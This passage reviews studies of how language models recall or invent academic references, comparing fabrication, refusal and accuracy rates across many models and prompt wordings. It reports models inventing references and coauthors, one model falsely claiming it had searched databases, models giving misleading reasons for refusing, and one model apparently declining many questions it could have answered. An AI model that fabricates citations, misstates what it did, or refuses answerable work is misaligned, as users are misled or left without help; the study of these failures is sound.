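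But GPT-4o could also pass this test on a paper it had never seen, by ruling out the lists that look wrong. Real teams often come from one country or one laboratory, so a list of five Korean names looks more like a team than a random mixture of names does. The title may also hint at where the authors work.

The team saw part of this problem and built two harder versions. In one, each wrong list is the true list with one author replaced by someone else from the field. In the other, each wrong list keeps the first author and replaces one of the others with someone who has published with the first author. For single-author papers, the wrong answers in this version are three of the author's collaborators. The table compares the three versions with GPT-4o's open answers, scored as 1 minus the error.

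| Citations | Open answer | Random lists | One name swapped, same field | One name swapped, real collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.009 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.528 |
| 129–256 | 0.075 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.787 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.271 | 0.982 | 0.940 | 0.868 |
| Over 4,096 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.945 |

The high scores with one name swapped may partly reflect a clue that the swap creates. Call the true authors A, B, C and D, and suppose the three wrong lists are E, B, C, D, then A, F, C, D, and then A, B, G, D. Each true author appears on at least three of the four lists, while E, F and G appear once each. Someone who had never heard of these people could choose A, B, C, D because it is the only list without a name that appears just once. This works whenever the swaps fall in different places, so it can also help in the collaborator version if the paper has three or more authors.

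GPT-4o evidently did more than count names. If it had only counted, its scores in the two harder versions should have been close, but for the least cited papers the score fell from 0.782 to 0.528 when the replacement was a real collaborator instead of a stranger. Two-author papers may explain some of the drop, because the collaborator version always swaps the second name. The score probably fell because a collaborator doesn't stand out among people who publish together, as a stranger does. A model can spot the stranger if it knows something about who works with whom and on what, even if it doesn't remember the particular paper.

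Scores in the collaborator version rise with citation count, which fits both explanations. A highly cited paper's author list probably appears more often in the training data, but everything else its authors wrote also appears more often.

A simple control would help separate the two. It would show GPT-4o the same four lists without the title and measure how often it still picks the right one, since those correct picks couldn't come from memory of the paper. Zhong and colleagues don't report such a control, and their own search of open training text found almost no trace of the least cited papers, which gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4o remembers them. They also draw on signs of a paper's prominence inside two open models, which a later section covers. From the recognition test alone, it seems safe to say that GPT-4o has stored more about researchers than its open answers reveal, but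 it is much less certain that it has stored the author lists of papers that almost nobody cites.

### Journals, years and universities

Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* tested models on facts other than author names. He gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked for each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation and number of citations. The set combined articles from eight large journals with roughly the 1,000 most cited articles of that year and about 1,000 uncited articles. He asked GPT-4.1 and five open models the same questions about the last two groups.

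| Correct answers | GPT-4o-mini, uncited | GPT-4o-mini, most cited | GPT-4.1, uncited | GPT-4.1, most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 2.7% | 32.6% | 6.4% | 56.8% |
| Year | 29.8% | 48.4% | 21.5% | 57.0% |
| Affiliation | 6.7% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Even GPT-4.1 named the wrong journal for more than 40% of the most cited articles, which had a median of 784 citations. The five open models named the right journal for between 24% and 40% of these articles, and for under 3% of uncited articles.

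An article's fame helped models most in naming its journal and much less in naming an author's affiliation. Thelwall points out that every paper that cites an article names its journal in the reference list, which doesn't include affiliations. Because this compares details of the same articles, it is good evidence that models learn such facts from reference lists. The affiliation scores are rough. Scopus, the database he used, doesn't link authors to institutions reliably, so he accepted the affiliation of any author.

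The results for individual journals show how much a model can get right by guessing from the topic. GPT-4o-mini named the right journal for 41.7% of articles in *Physical Review B*, which had a median of 9 citations, but for only 18.4% of those in *Nature Communications*, which had a median of 46. The model probably didn't remember the physics articles any better. Its most common answer for them was a sister journal, *Physical Review Letters*, so it seems to have recognised the kind of physics and picked between the likely journals. For *Energies* it was right 26 times out of 7,976, and its most common answer was *Renewable Energy*, a reasonable guess from the topic.

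Wrong affiliations follow a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini gave the University of California, Berkeley as the affiliation for 1,845 of the 5,048 *Physical Review B* articles and was right for 26 of them. In five of the ten groups of articles, its most common answer was "University of XYZ", a dummy name. Thelwall counted dummy answers as wrong, although they don't mislead anyone.

However, he found that within a single journal, GPT-4o-mini was not reliably better on the more cited articles, and in *Chemical Engineering Journal* it was worse. That journal's most cited article in the set, about using the blood-pressure drug losartan to protect steel from acid, had 448 citations. The model assigned it to the *Journal of Hazardous Materials*, dated it 2023 and estimated that it had no citations.

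This is a fair challenge, because comparing articles within one journal removes much of the help a model gets from the topic. But most articles in these journals have fewer than 100 citations, and in the author test the share of invented names fell only from 98% in the lowest citation band to about 90% for papers with 65–128 citations. A small model might well show no improvement over that range. Both studies suggest that citations make a large difference only for the small share of papers with hundreds or thousands of them.

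### When the model chooses the papers

The researchers chose the papers in the tests so far, but a model that is asked for references can choose papers it recalls well. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one metadata error, and 17 matched no known paper.

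Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose. Coauthors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable throughout. The proposed explanation is that blogs and lectures mention titles and first authors, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. This agrees with findings by Thelwall and by Zhong and colleagues. However, titles ranked high partly because the study used them as the main test of whether a paper existed, so a reference with a badly wrong title usually counted as a fabrication and was excluded from this comparison.

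By contrast, the accuracy of the year had no relation to citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* suggests that the model guesses when the topic was popular instead of recalling the year. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four examples the study prints of wrong references to highly cited papers, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The model may have known the years and changed them to fit the request.

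The study also proposes two thresholds. The model begins to shift from guessing references to recalling them when a paper has about 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 it reproduces them almost word for word. A careful reader might not rely on either number, because they rest on 100 references from one field and one model. The upper threshold is the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references. The model still made errors on several papers well above it, including one with 12,218 citations, for which it gave the wrong year and journal.

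A paper's fame can itself cause errors. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 gave most of the right authors and the journal of the 2020 article, but the title it gave, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", belongs to neither paper. The model seems to have blended the two papers with surveys of the same subject.

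Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as the paper had. GPT-4o produced 274,497 references, and 116,939 (43%) matched a record in a large database. The matching rules were strict, so the share that exist is probably somewhat higher.

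About 90% of the real references that GPT-4o suggested were among the top 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists. The model also tended to suggest papers with short titles and one to three authors, which are easier to reproduce correctly. Because the model could choose which papers to name, this bias helps explain how 43% of its references were real when models get nearly every author of an ordinary paper wrong.

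Only 8.78% of the real references GPT-4o gave appeared in the reference list of the paper in question, so it was not just reciting memorised lists. The titles it gave were about as close in subject to that paper as the titles the paper cited, and the titles of invented references were slightly closer still. An invented title can borrow its words from the abstract, whereas a real one was written for some other paper. A title that fits the topic perfectly is therefore no sign that the reference is real.

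Algaba and colleagues required a fixed number of references, which pushes a model to invent some when it can't recall enough real papers. The effect seems small, because the share of real references fell only slightly as the number requested grew (a correlation of −0.10).

### Older models with no way to decline

As of October 2026, the newest of the main models in these experiments is about a year old, and the model used in the largest reference test is more than two years old.

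| Model | Released | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Zhong and colleagues; Algaba and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Thelwall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Thelwall; *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Zhong and colleagues |

Current models may well do better, but models have so far improved mainly on famous papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than half of GPT-4o's error in the top band but almost the same error in the bottom one. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, the share of correct journals rose by 24 percentage points for the most cited articles and by less than 4 for uncited ones. These models differ in size and maker as well as age, so the comparisons are weak evidence of a trend. Still, even a better model can learn little about a paper that barely appears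 in its training data.

A more basic limit is that these experiments don't let the model decline to answer. If a model gets 98 of 100 obscure papers wrong when it must answer, we can't tell from the test whether it would decline nearly all of those questions in a chatbot or answer every one.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a model gives an answer. In a pilot, Thelwall asked the model to "report" the details of each article, and it often left fields blank or replied that the title and abstract didn't contain the information. When he changed the verb to "guess", most of the blanks disappeared. The computer science test was less strict because its prompt let GPT-4.1 leave uncertain fields empty, but the required format still gave it no way to indicate that it couldn't name five papers on the topic.

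Zhong and colleagues accept that their rates may overstate how often a chatbot would volunteer false authors. They propose repeating the test and allowing "unknown" as an answer, to see how many of the errors on obscure papers would become refusals.

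## Experiments that allow refusal: how often models invent or decline

In September 2026, Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models to supply a missing reference, let them decline, and counted refusals as a separate result. Most models hardly ever declined, although together they fabricated more than half of the references. One recent model declined about half the time, which gave it the lowest fabrication rate, but its answers were not the most reliable.

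### Filling a gap in a biomedical paper

The 69 passages came from published papers in ten areas, such as cardiology and public health. In 50 of them, the missing reference was one the team had already identified as fabricated. In the other 19, the missing reference was real. The models came from eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026. The team gave each model two versions of the prompt several times and, where the developer allowed it, varied the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each token. After removing 359 empty or broken replies, they had 24,518 to classify.

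| Category | Does the title match a real paper? | Does an identifier lead to that paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Yes | Yes |
| Partial match | Yes | No |
| Fabricated | No | Not considered |
| Declined | The model gave no reference | Not considered |

The test for a fabricated reference depended only on the title. Software searched for each title in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and in Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a record's title was at least 90% similar, a person checked whether it was the same paper. If no paper matched, the reference counted as fabricated. A reference with a real title therefore did not count as fabricated even if all its authors were invented. A real paper could count as fabricated if its title was heavily reworded or, as the team acknowledges, if it was missing from all four indexes.

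In one partial match, a model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

A stricter measure, "correct in every field", covers verifiable references whose journal, year and authors are also right. The model could name any paper, as long as it described that paper correctly. It didn't have to find the reference the team had removed, which would have been impossible for the 50 passages where no such paper existed.

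Those 50 passages may make the test harder than ordinary use. If someone once invented a reference for a claim, perhaps no real paper supports it, which would leave a model with little to recall. Topaz and colleagues adjusted for differences in the mix of passages each model received and found little change. But they don't report a separate fabrication rate for the 19 ordinary passages, so the size of this effect is unclear. The models weren't repeating the published fabrications. The titles they produced had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fake ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

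### Most models almost never decline

Of all the replies, 55.4% were fabricated, 30.9% were verifiable and 12.0% were partial matches. The models declined only 1.7% of the time. Just 14.9% of replies were correct in every field.

These averages depend on which models the team chose, and the differences between models are enormous. The table shows nine of the 26.

| Model | Released | Verifiable | Partial match | Fabricated | Declined |
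|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 77.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 76.6% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 49.0% | 10.6% | 40.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 34.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 32.7% | 14.9% |
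| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 10.8% | 17.7% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 3B | Dec 2025 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 account for about 85% of the refusals. Both replied that they couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. Ministral 3B never declined, even though it didn't produce a single verifiable reference, so weakness on a task evidently doesn't make a model cautious about it.

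The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their replies and got every field right in 31.8%. These results are better than those for the full set, but about half of the fabrications came from Mistral Small. The other four models fabricated about 24% of their replies, so 35.3% is not a good estimate of the rate for a leading model in 2026.

Size seems to matter more than release date. Whenever a developer supplied models of different sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 13.1%, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether a model's weights were public made less difference. The open model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of its replies, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

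### Real papers with the wrong authors

When a model produced a verifiable reference, it nearly always got the journal (97.1%) and year (95.8%) right, but it got the author list right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the model had invented the others. The forced author test showed the same weakness.

The score for years is higher here than in Thelwall's test, where GPT-4.1 dated only 57% of highly cited articles correctly. One reason is that the model chose which papers to cite, whereas Thelwall selected the articles himself. A verifiable reference must also include a working identifier, so this group contains mostly papers that the model recalled unusually well. Among the partial matches, the year was right only 65.0% of the time.

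Topaz and colleagues marked an author list as correct if its names matched the start of the true list, in order, by surname and first initial. For a paper with three authors, a model could write "Tamm et al." and get full credit, while a model that listed all three but made a mistake in the last name got none. This might affect comparisons between models, because some may shorten lists more often than others.

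Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same share of verifiable references, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of all replies from Opus were correct in every field, the highest share in the study, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet. GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%.

Some results are harder to explain as differences in knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, named the authors correctly in 53.9% of its verifiable references, while the newer GPT-4o did so in only 29.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about half as many verifiable references, so perhaps these were only to famous papers, whose authors are easier to recall. GPT-4o may also have written longer author lists. The number of names each model gave would help to decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report it.

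### Is it better to decline half the time?

Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 199 of its 382 replies and fabricated a reference in 39. That is 10.2% of all its replies, the lowest rate in the study, but 21.3% of the 183 replies in which it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of all its replies. Because it declined only 2.6% of the time, its rate among answers is nearly the same, at about 13%.

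For 100 questions, the two models would give roughly these results:

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | 3 |
| Fabricated reference | 10 | 13 |
| Title of a real paper | 38 | 84 |
| Of these, correct in every field | about 23 | 20 |

(The 23 is an estimate. It assumes that Opus 4.8 makes errors in the journal and year about as often as the other two Claude models discussed above.)

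Sonnet is the better choice for someone who looks up every title before using it. It leads them to 84 real papers instead of 38, with only three more searches that find nothing. Wrong coauthors do little harm, because the catalogue record lists the right ones.

For someone who copies references straight into a document, Opus 4.8 is a better choice than Sonnet. Sonnet would give this person 20 fully correct references and about 77 with errors, while Opus 4.8 would give slightly more correct references and only about 25 with errors. Neither model is suitable for copying without checking, though. Opus 4.6 would give about 55 correct references, far more than either, but also more fabricated ones.

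A difference of three fabrications per 100 questions is also too small to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 6.3% to 14.4%, which includes Sonnet's rate.

If Opus 4.8 declined the questions it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should be unusually reliable. We can't test this directly, but we can make a rough comparison with Opus 4.6, which came out three months earlier and almost never declined. About 19% of Opus 4.6's answers were fabricated, slightly less than the 21.3% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Opus 4.8 declined many questions it could have answered. On SimpleQA, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

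This comparison has weaknesses. The two models may differ in what they remember, and 382 replies is the fewest for any model in the study. The refusals may also depend on the prompt's wording. Each model received two versions, and a model that nearly always declined on one and rarely on the other would also end up near 50%. Topaz and colleagues don't give separate results for each version.

### Asking for recent work, or for a fixed number of references

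The wording of a request can change the results as much as the choice of model. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. When the prompt did not constrain the systems, unsupported claims were the more common problem.

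This makes sense, since a document that doesn't need references has fewer chances to include a fake one. But dropping the requirement doesn't remove the problem, because the reader then gets unsupported claims instead of false references, and those claims may be harder to check. With only 36 documents from four systems, the study can show a tendency but not much about individual products.

Zhao and colleagues tested three requirements separately and then together. One limited publication years, which caused the collapse described earlier. Another asked for a literature survey with eight references instead of five, and the third told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The table gives the share of references that matched a real record and the share that matched so poorly that the team called them fabricated. The rest fell in between.

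| Prompt | Claude Sonnet: existing | Claude Sonnet: fabricated | GPT-4o: existing | GPT-4o: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 15.7% | 23.5% | 28.1% |
| Recent years only | 11.9% | 34.7% | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| Survey with eight references | 47.5% | 16.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| No claim to memorised documents | 34.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 31.7% |
| All three | 10.6% | 35.9% | 0.5% | 45.2% |

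The survey prompt called for more references from Claude Sonnet, and a larger share of them existed. A broad survey probably leaves more room for a field's standard works, which the model can recall.

Of the 35 references in the middle category that the team checked by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. The true fabrication rates are therefore probably higher than the table shows.

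Zhao and colleagues had no category for refusals, but their counts suggest there were very few. When asked for five references, the four models gave between 4.90 and 5.01 on average. GPT-4o returned about as many references as the prompt asked for even when almost none of them existed.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit by the engineer M. Z. Naser, compares two prompts given to ten models on the same topics. One asked for the "most important and influential" papers, and the other for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The share of hallucinated references was 55.0% with the first prompt and 74.1% with the second. Every model hallucinated more with the second prompt, with increases ranging from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. This is strong evidence that the effect is general, since the models came from six developers.

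Rates also vary by subject. The audit's overall rate was 26.6% for language technology and AI but 50.1% for structural engineering, where much of the literature appears in subscription journals. Naser also describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

The audit's data don't support one of its main conclusions. Naser reports that no model produced a formal citation in 3,030 replies when nobody asked for one, and infers that requests for citations cause hallucinated references. But the instructions for those replies prohibited citing papers or authors. The result shows that the models followed those instructions, but gives little evidence of what they would do if the prompt didn't mention citations.

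### An exact number and no apologies

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report rates from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, a range almost as wide as in the biomedical test. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and collected 331,809.

The prompt practically rules out declining. It requires exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, forbids an empty list and specifies "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies". It also requires the references to be "realistic and credible", which need not mean real. The software couldn't read an apology as a list, and Xu and colleagues left such replies out of the hallucination rate. A model therefore couldn't lower its rate by declining part of the task, although it could in the biomedical test.

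Claude Sonnet 4 followed the required format in every reply, and 21.84% of its references were invalid. So the same developer may have a cautious model in one test and a completely compliant model in another. The instructions probably explain some of that difference.

As in the biomedical test, only titles counted, with a threshold of 90% similarity. The team compared each title with a computer science database, Google Scholar and the wider web. They then manually checked 400 of the references classified as invalid and confirmed that 392 were, so the measurement looks sound.

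Much of the range seems to come from what the models have learned. Across the 13 models, 28.8% of references were invalid in research on language processing and 80.2% in research on digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a mixed category called "other computer science". Across all models, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The number of references requested made no consistent difference.

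DeepSeek's rate was also low because the task was easy. The model could name almost any paper in a field, and many of the most frequent valid answers were classics or textbooks, such as *Introduction to Algorithms*. The prompt also included a representative paper, which a model could have repeated. This probably happened, because one of the most common valid answers for computer networks was "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm", which is not a famous paper.

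Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for the field of artificial intelligence was invalid, and most of them combined parts copied from the example papers in the prompt.

The published range mixes replies with and without online search. Without search, the rates run from 14.7% to 95.3%, which is nearly the same range. GPT-5's rate changes more, from 42.5% without search to 59.0% with it. This doesn't show that search makes references worse, because Xu and colleagues turned search on through a third-party service, along with an instruction to reason step by step, and they warn that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

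### Asking again

A user who doubts a reference may not be able to rely on a model to check it. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each one was real and accurate. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 27% of the time.

A score that far below chance suggests that the references were unusually misleading. Some published errors are slight changes to real titles. One wrong title for a well-known paper on image recognition appeared in 16 papers, so a model may well have learned the wrong version. The test probably exaggerates how badly models would judge ordinary references, but it gives no reason to rely on their judgment.

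Repeating the original question works better. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 28.6% of references that appeared in only one of three attempts matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Agreement between models looked even more useful. Only 16.5% of titles from a single model were real, compared with 95.6% of titles from three or more models.

These figures may be too optimistic. In part of the audit, the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt instead of recalling them. Those papers would recur and would nearly all be real. The overall results seem to include them, because the audit's total hallucination rate is 41.7%, lower than the 55.0% and 74.1% for the two wordings that asked for recall.

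However, GhostCite found a similar pattern in lists that the models wrote themselves. Across repeated runs, DeepSeek repeated valid titles much more often than invalid ones (0.58 against 0.23, where 0 means no repetition), and the other 12 models also repeated valid titles more often. A lack of repetition is a useful warning sign, though a model can also repeat an error.

### Does permission to say "I don't know" help?

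None of these experiments clearly included an instruction that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. Topaz and colleagues allowed for models declining by recording it as a separate result, but their prompts asked for complete bibliographic details. They plan to publish the exact wording, which will show whether the prompts mentioned declining.

Naser's audit comes closest to allowing refusal in its instructions. Naser told models to "only cite papers you are confident exist", but also asked for at least eight. A model that is confident about fewer than eight papers can't follow both instructions. Judging by their high error rates, most of the models seem to have prioritized reaching eight.

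GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano may have resolved the conflict differently. They gave 3,555 and 3,293 references, while each of the other eight models gave at least 6,800. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident, which would mean declining without saying so. This is possible, but it would make GPT-5-mini's rate of 11.4%, the lowest in the audit, harder to interpret. If it recalled few papers on its own and still picked five from each list, easy picks from the lists make up an unusually large part of its total.

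A better experiment would ask the same questions with three different prompts. The first would require an answer, the second would not mention declining, and the third would invite the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. The questions should include papers that nearly any model can recall, because a model that declines everything would otherwise look perfect. Comparing the answers under the first prompt with the refusals under the third would show whether the model declined the questions it would have got wrong.

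Permission to decline probably wouldn't be enough on its own to stop models from inventing references. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 still invented birthdays after an instruction to answer only if it knew, and models told the penalty for errors still guessed too often. But those questions weren't about references, and a model that declines to guess a birthday may still answer when asked for a reference.

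### Why the rates don't form one trend

These percentages come from different tests, so putting them in order of date doesn't reliably show whether models are improving. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Comparing GPT-4's 18% with the 35.3% for the biomedical test's 2026 models would misleadingly suggest that references became twice as bad in three years.

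A different choice of studies gives the opposite impression. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) found that 86% of the references ChatGPT gave to support its answers did not exist. Comparing that figure with DeepSeek's 14% in GhostCite makes progress look very large.

Neither comparison means much, because results for even a single old model vary widely between tests. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), GPT-3.5 hallucinated 36% of the references it presented as real. Walters and Wilder found 55%, and Topaz and colleagues found 61.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4, the 2024 study gives 5.4% counting only references the model presented as real, and 23.1% including those the model openly called fictional.

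Newer models vary just as much. This table shows the share of fabricated or hallucinated references for models that appear in more than one study. GhostCite's results include only runs without search.

| Model | Topaz and colleagues | *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.7% |
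| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | not tested | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best of these models in the biomedical test but the worst of all ten in Naser's audit. Because the ranking differs between the studies, we can't correct for their differences by raising or lowering every score by a few points.

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. A model that fills a gap in a particular passage has less choice than one that lists important papers on a broad topic. The tests also cover different fields and differ in how freely models can decline to answer. The freedom to decline helps Haiku in the biomedical test.

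The scoring rules matter at least as much. Naser's software gave each reference up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, although Topaz and colleagues would recognise it as a real paper. When Naser lowered the cutoff to 65, Haiku's hallucination rate fell from 56.8% to 22.8% and GPT-4o-mini's from 45.3% to 16.7%. The lower cutoff is probably more accurate for judging whether a paper exists, because 71 of 75 references scoring between the two cutoffs proved real in a follow-up check by a model with web search.

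Results can agree quite well when the tasks are similar. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for gaps in machine learning papers. Between 64% and 68% of the references existed. In the biomedical gap-filling test, 64.1% of GPT-4o's references had the title of a real paper. The match may be partly luck, since the fields are different, but it suggests that the results depend a good deal on the type of task.

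The safest way to look for a trend is therefore to stay within one study. These are OpenAI's main models in the biomedical test:

| Model | Released | Fabricated | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 61.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% |

None of these models declined more than 0.5% of the time, so refusals don't explain the lower fabrication rates. The fabrication rate hardly changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell by more than half with GPT-5.5. Topaz and colleagues point out that a newer model's training data also extends later, so it may have seen more of the relevant literature. GPT-5.5's improvement on biomedical references could therefore come from better recall, from training on more of the literature, or both.

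## Recorded replies: requests for the document, referrals and placeholder names

Transcripts show what a model wrote when it refused, which a count of refusals leaves out. The model may refer the user to Google Scholar, falsely report having run a search, or decline and then list names anyway. But transcripts rarely show how common each kind of reply is.

### Asking three models for a researcher's coauthors

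Kalhor and Mashhadi printed 30 such replies from their test of DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model from the French company Mistral. The models could not search the web. Each was asked about 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions. Every researcher had a Google Scholar profile and more than 100 citations. Half came from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited quarter.

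The prompt was a request for the coauthors' full names, up to a stated number, separated by forward slashes with no extra spaces. The stated number was the number of coauthors listed on the researcher's Google Scholar profile. The prompt did not mention declining.

The score for each researcher is roughly the share of known coauthors that the model named:

score = coauthors found / coauthors listed

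When the reference list came from OpenAlex, which lists far more coauthors, the team divided by the smaller of the two databases' counts. Only surnames had to match, and a similarity of 60% was enough, so a model that wrote "Wang" got credit for a coauthor called Yang. The team also reported results with a stricter threshold of 90%. These are the average scores against OpenAlex:

| Model | Most cited, 60% | Least cited, 60% | Most cited, 90% | Least cited, 90% |
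|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

With the strict threshold, the models found two to three times as many coauthors for the most cited researchers as for the least cited. So many of the least cited group's matches at the 60% threshold must come from surnames that only look alike.

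Kalhor and Mashhadi calculated these averages after removing refusals, which they call "null" replies, and unsupported lists, which they call "ungrounded". They don't report how many replies they removed.

Their statistics do allow a rough estimate for Llama 4 Scout. They compared the two groups of researchers with a t-test, which divides the gap between the averages by a measure of chance variation:

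t = gap / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the spread of the scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies in the two groups. Llama's gap is 0.17 and its spread is 0.34, so with about 798 replies per group, t would be about 10. The published t is 5.51, which suggests that only around 500 of the 1,596 replies were usable. About 70% of those must concern highly cited researchers, because Llama's overall average of 0.44 is much closer to its average for them (0.49) than to its average for the least cited researchers (0.32). If so, only about 150 of its roughly 800 replies on the least cited researchers were usable. The same calculation suggests far smaller losses for the other two models.

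The thousand missing replies probably include invented lists that matched nobody, so they can't all be counted as refusals by Llama. Such lists are more likely for an obscure researcher.

### What the models wrote when they didn't answer

The appendix prints five null and five ungrounded replies from each model. The team chose these examples in equal numbers, so they show what kinds of replies the models can write but not how often the models write each kind.

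| Pattern | An example | Was it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| No access to databases | Llama 4 Scout replied that it had no search engine | Yes |
| Request for details | DeepSeek R1 asked the user to confirm the spelling, affiliation or specific publications | Makes no factual claim |
| Referral | Llama 4 Scout listed six sites, including Google Scholar and Scopus | Yes |
| Researcher not documented | DeepSeek R1 reported no "widely recognized public record" of an economist | Misleading at best |
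| Claim to have searched | Mixtral claimed to have "scoured various databases" | No |
| Placeholder names | Mixtral declined, then gave "Author 1" to "Author 8" | Yes, as a labelled example |

Many replies combine several of these patterns. Half of the 30 replies refer the user to at least one named database, and most of those also mention a lack of access or information.

The statement about access is true but doesn't explain the refusal. DeepSeek R1 also had no database when it correctly answered questions about famous researchers from parametric memory, so "I don't remember this person's coauthors reliably" would have been a more accurate reason. A user who believes the stated reason might conclude that any answer the model does give came from a database.

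Asking for the spelling was unlikely to help here, since the names came from the researchers' own profiles, though in general a misspelled name could prevent a model from recalling someone. Asking for an affiliation is more useful. Kalhor and Mashhadi acknowledge that their prompt didn't distinguish between people with the same name. In one reply, Mixtral described the researcher as a journalist and video game critic, and a journalist with that name may exist.

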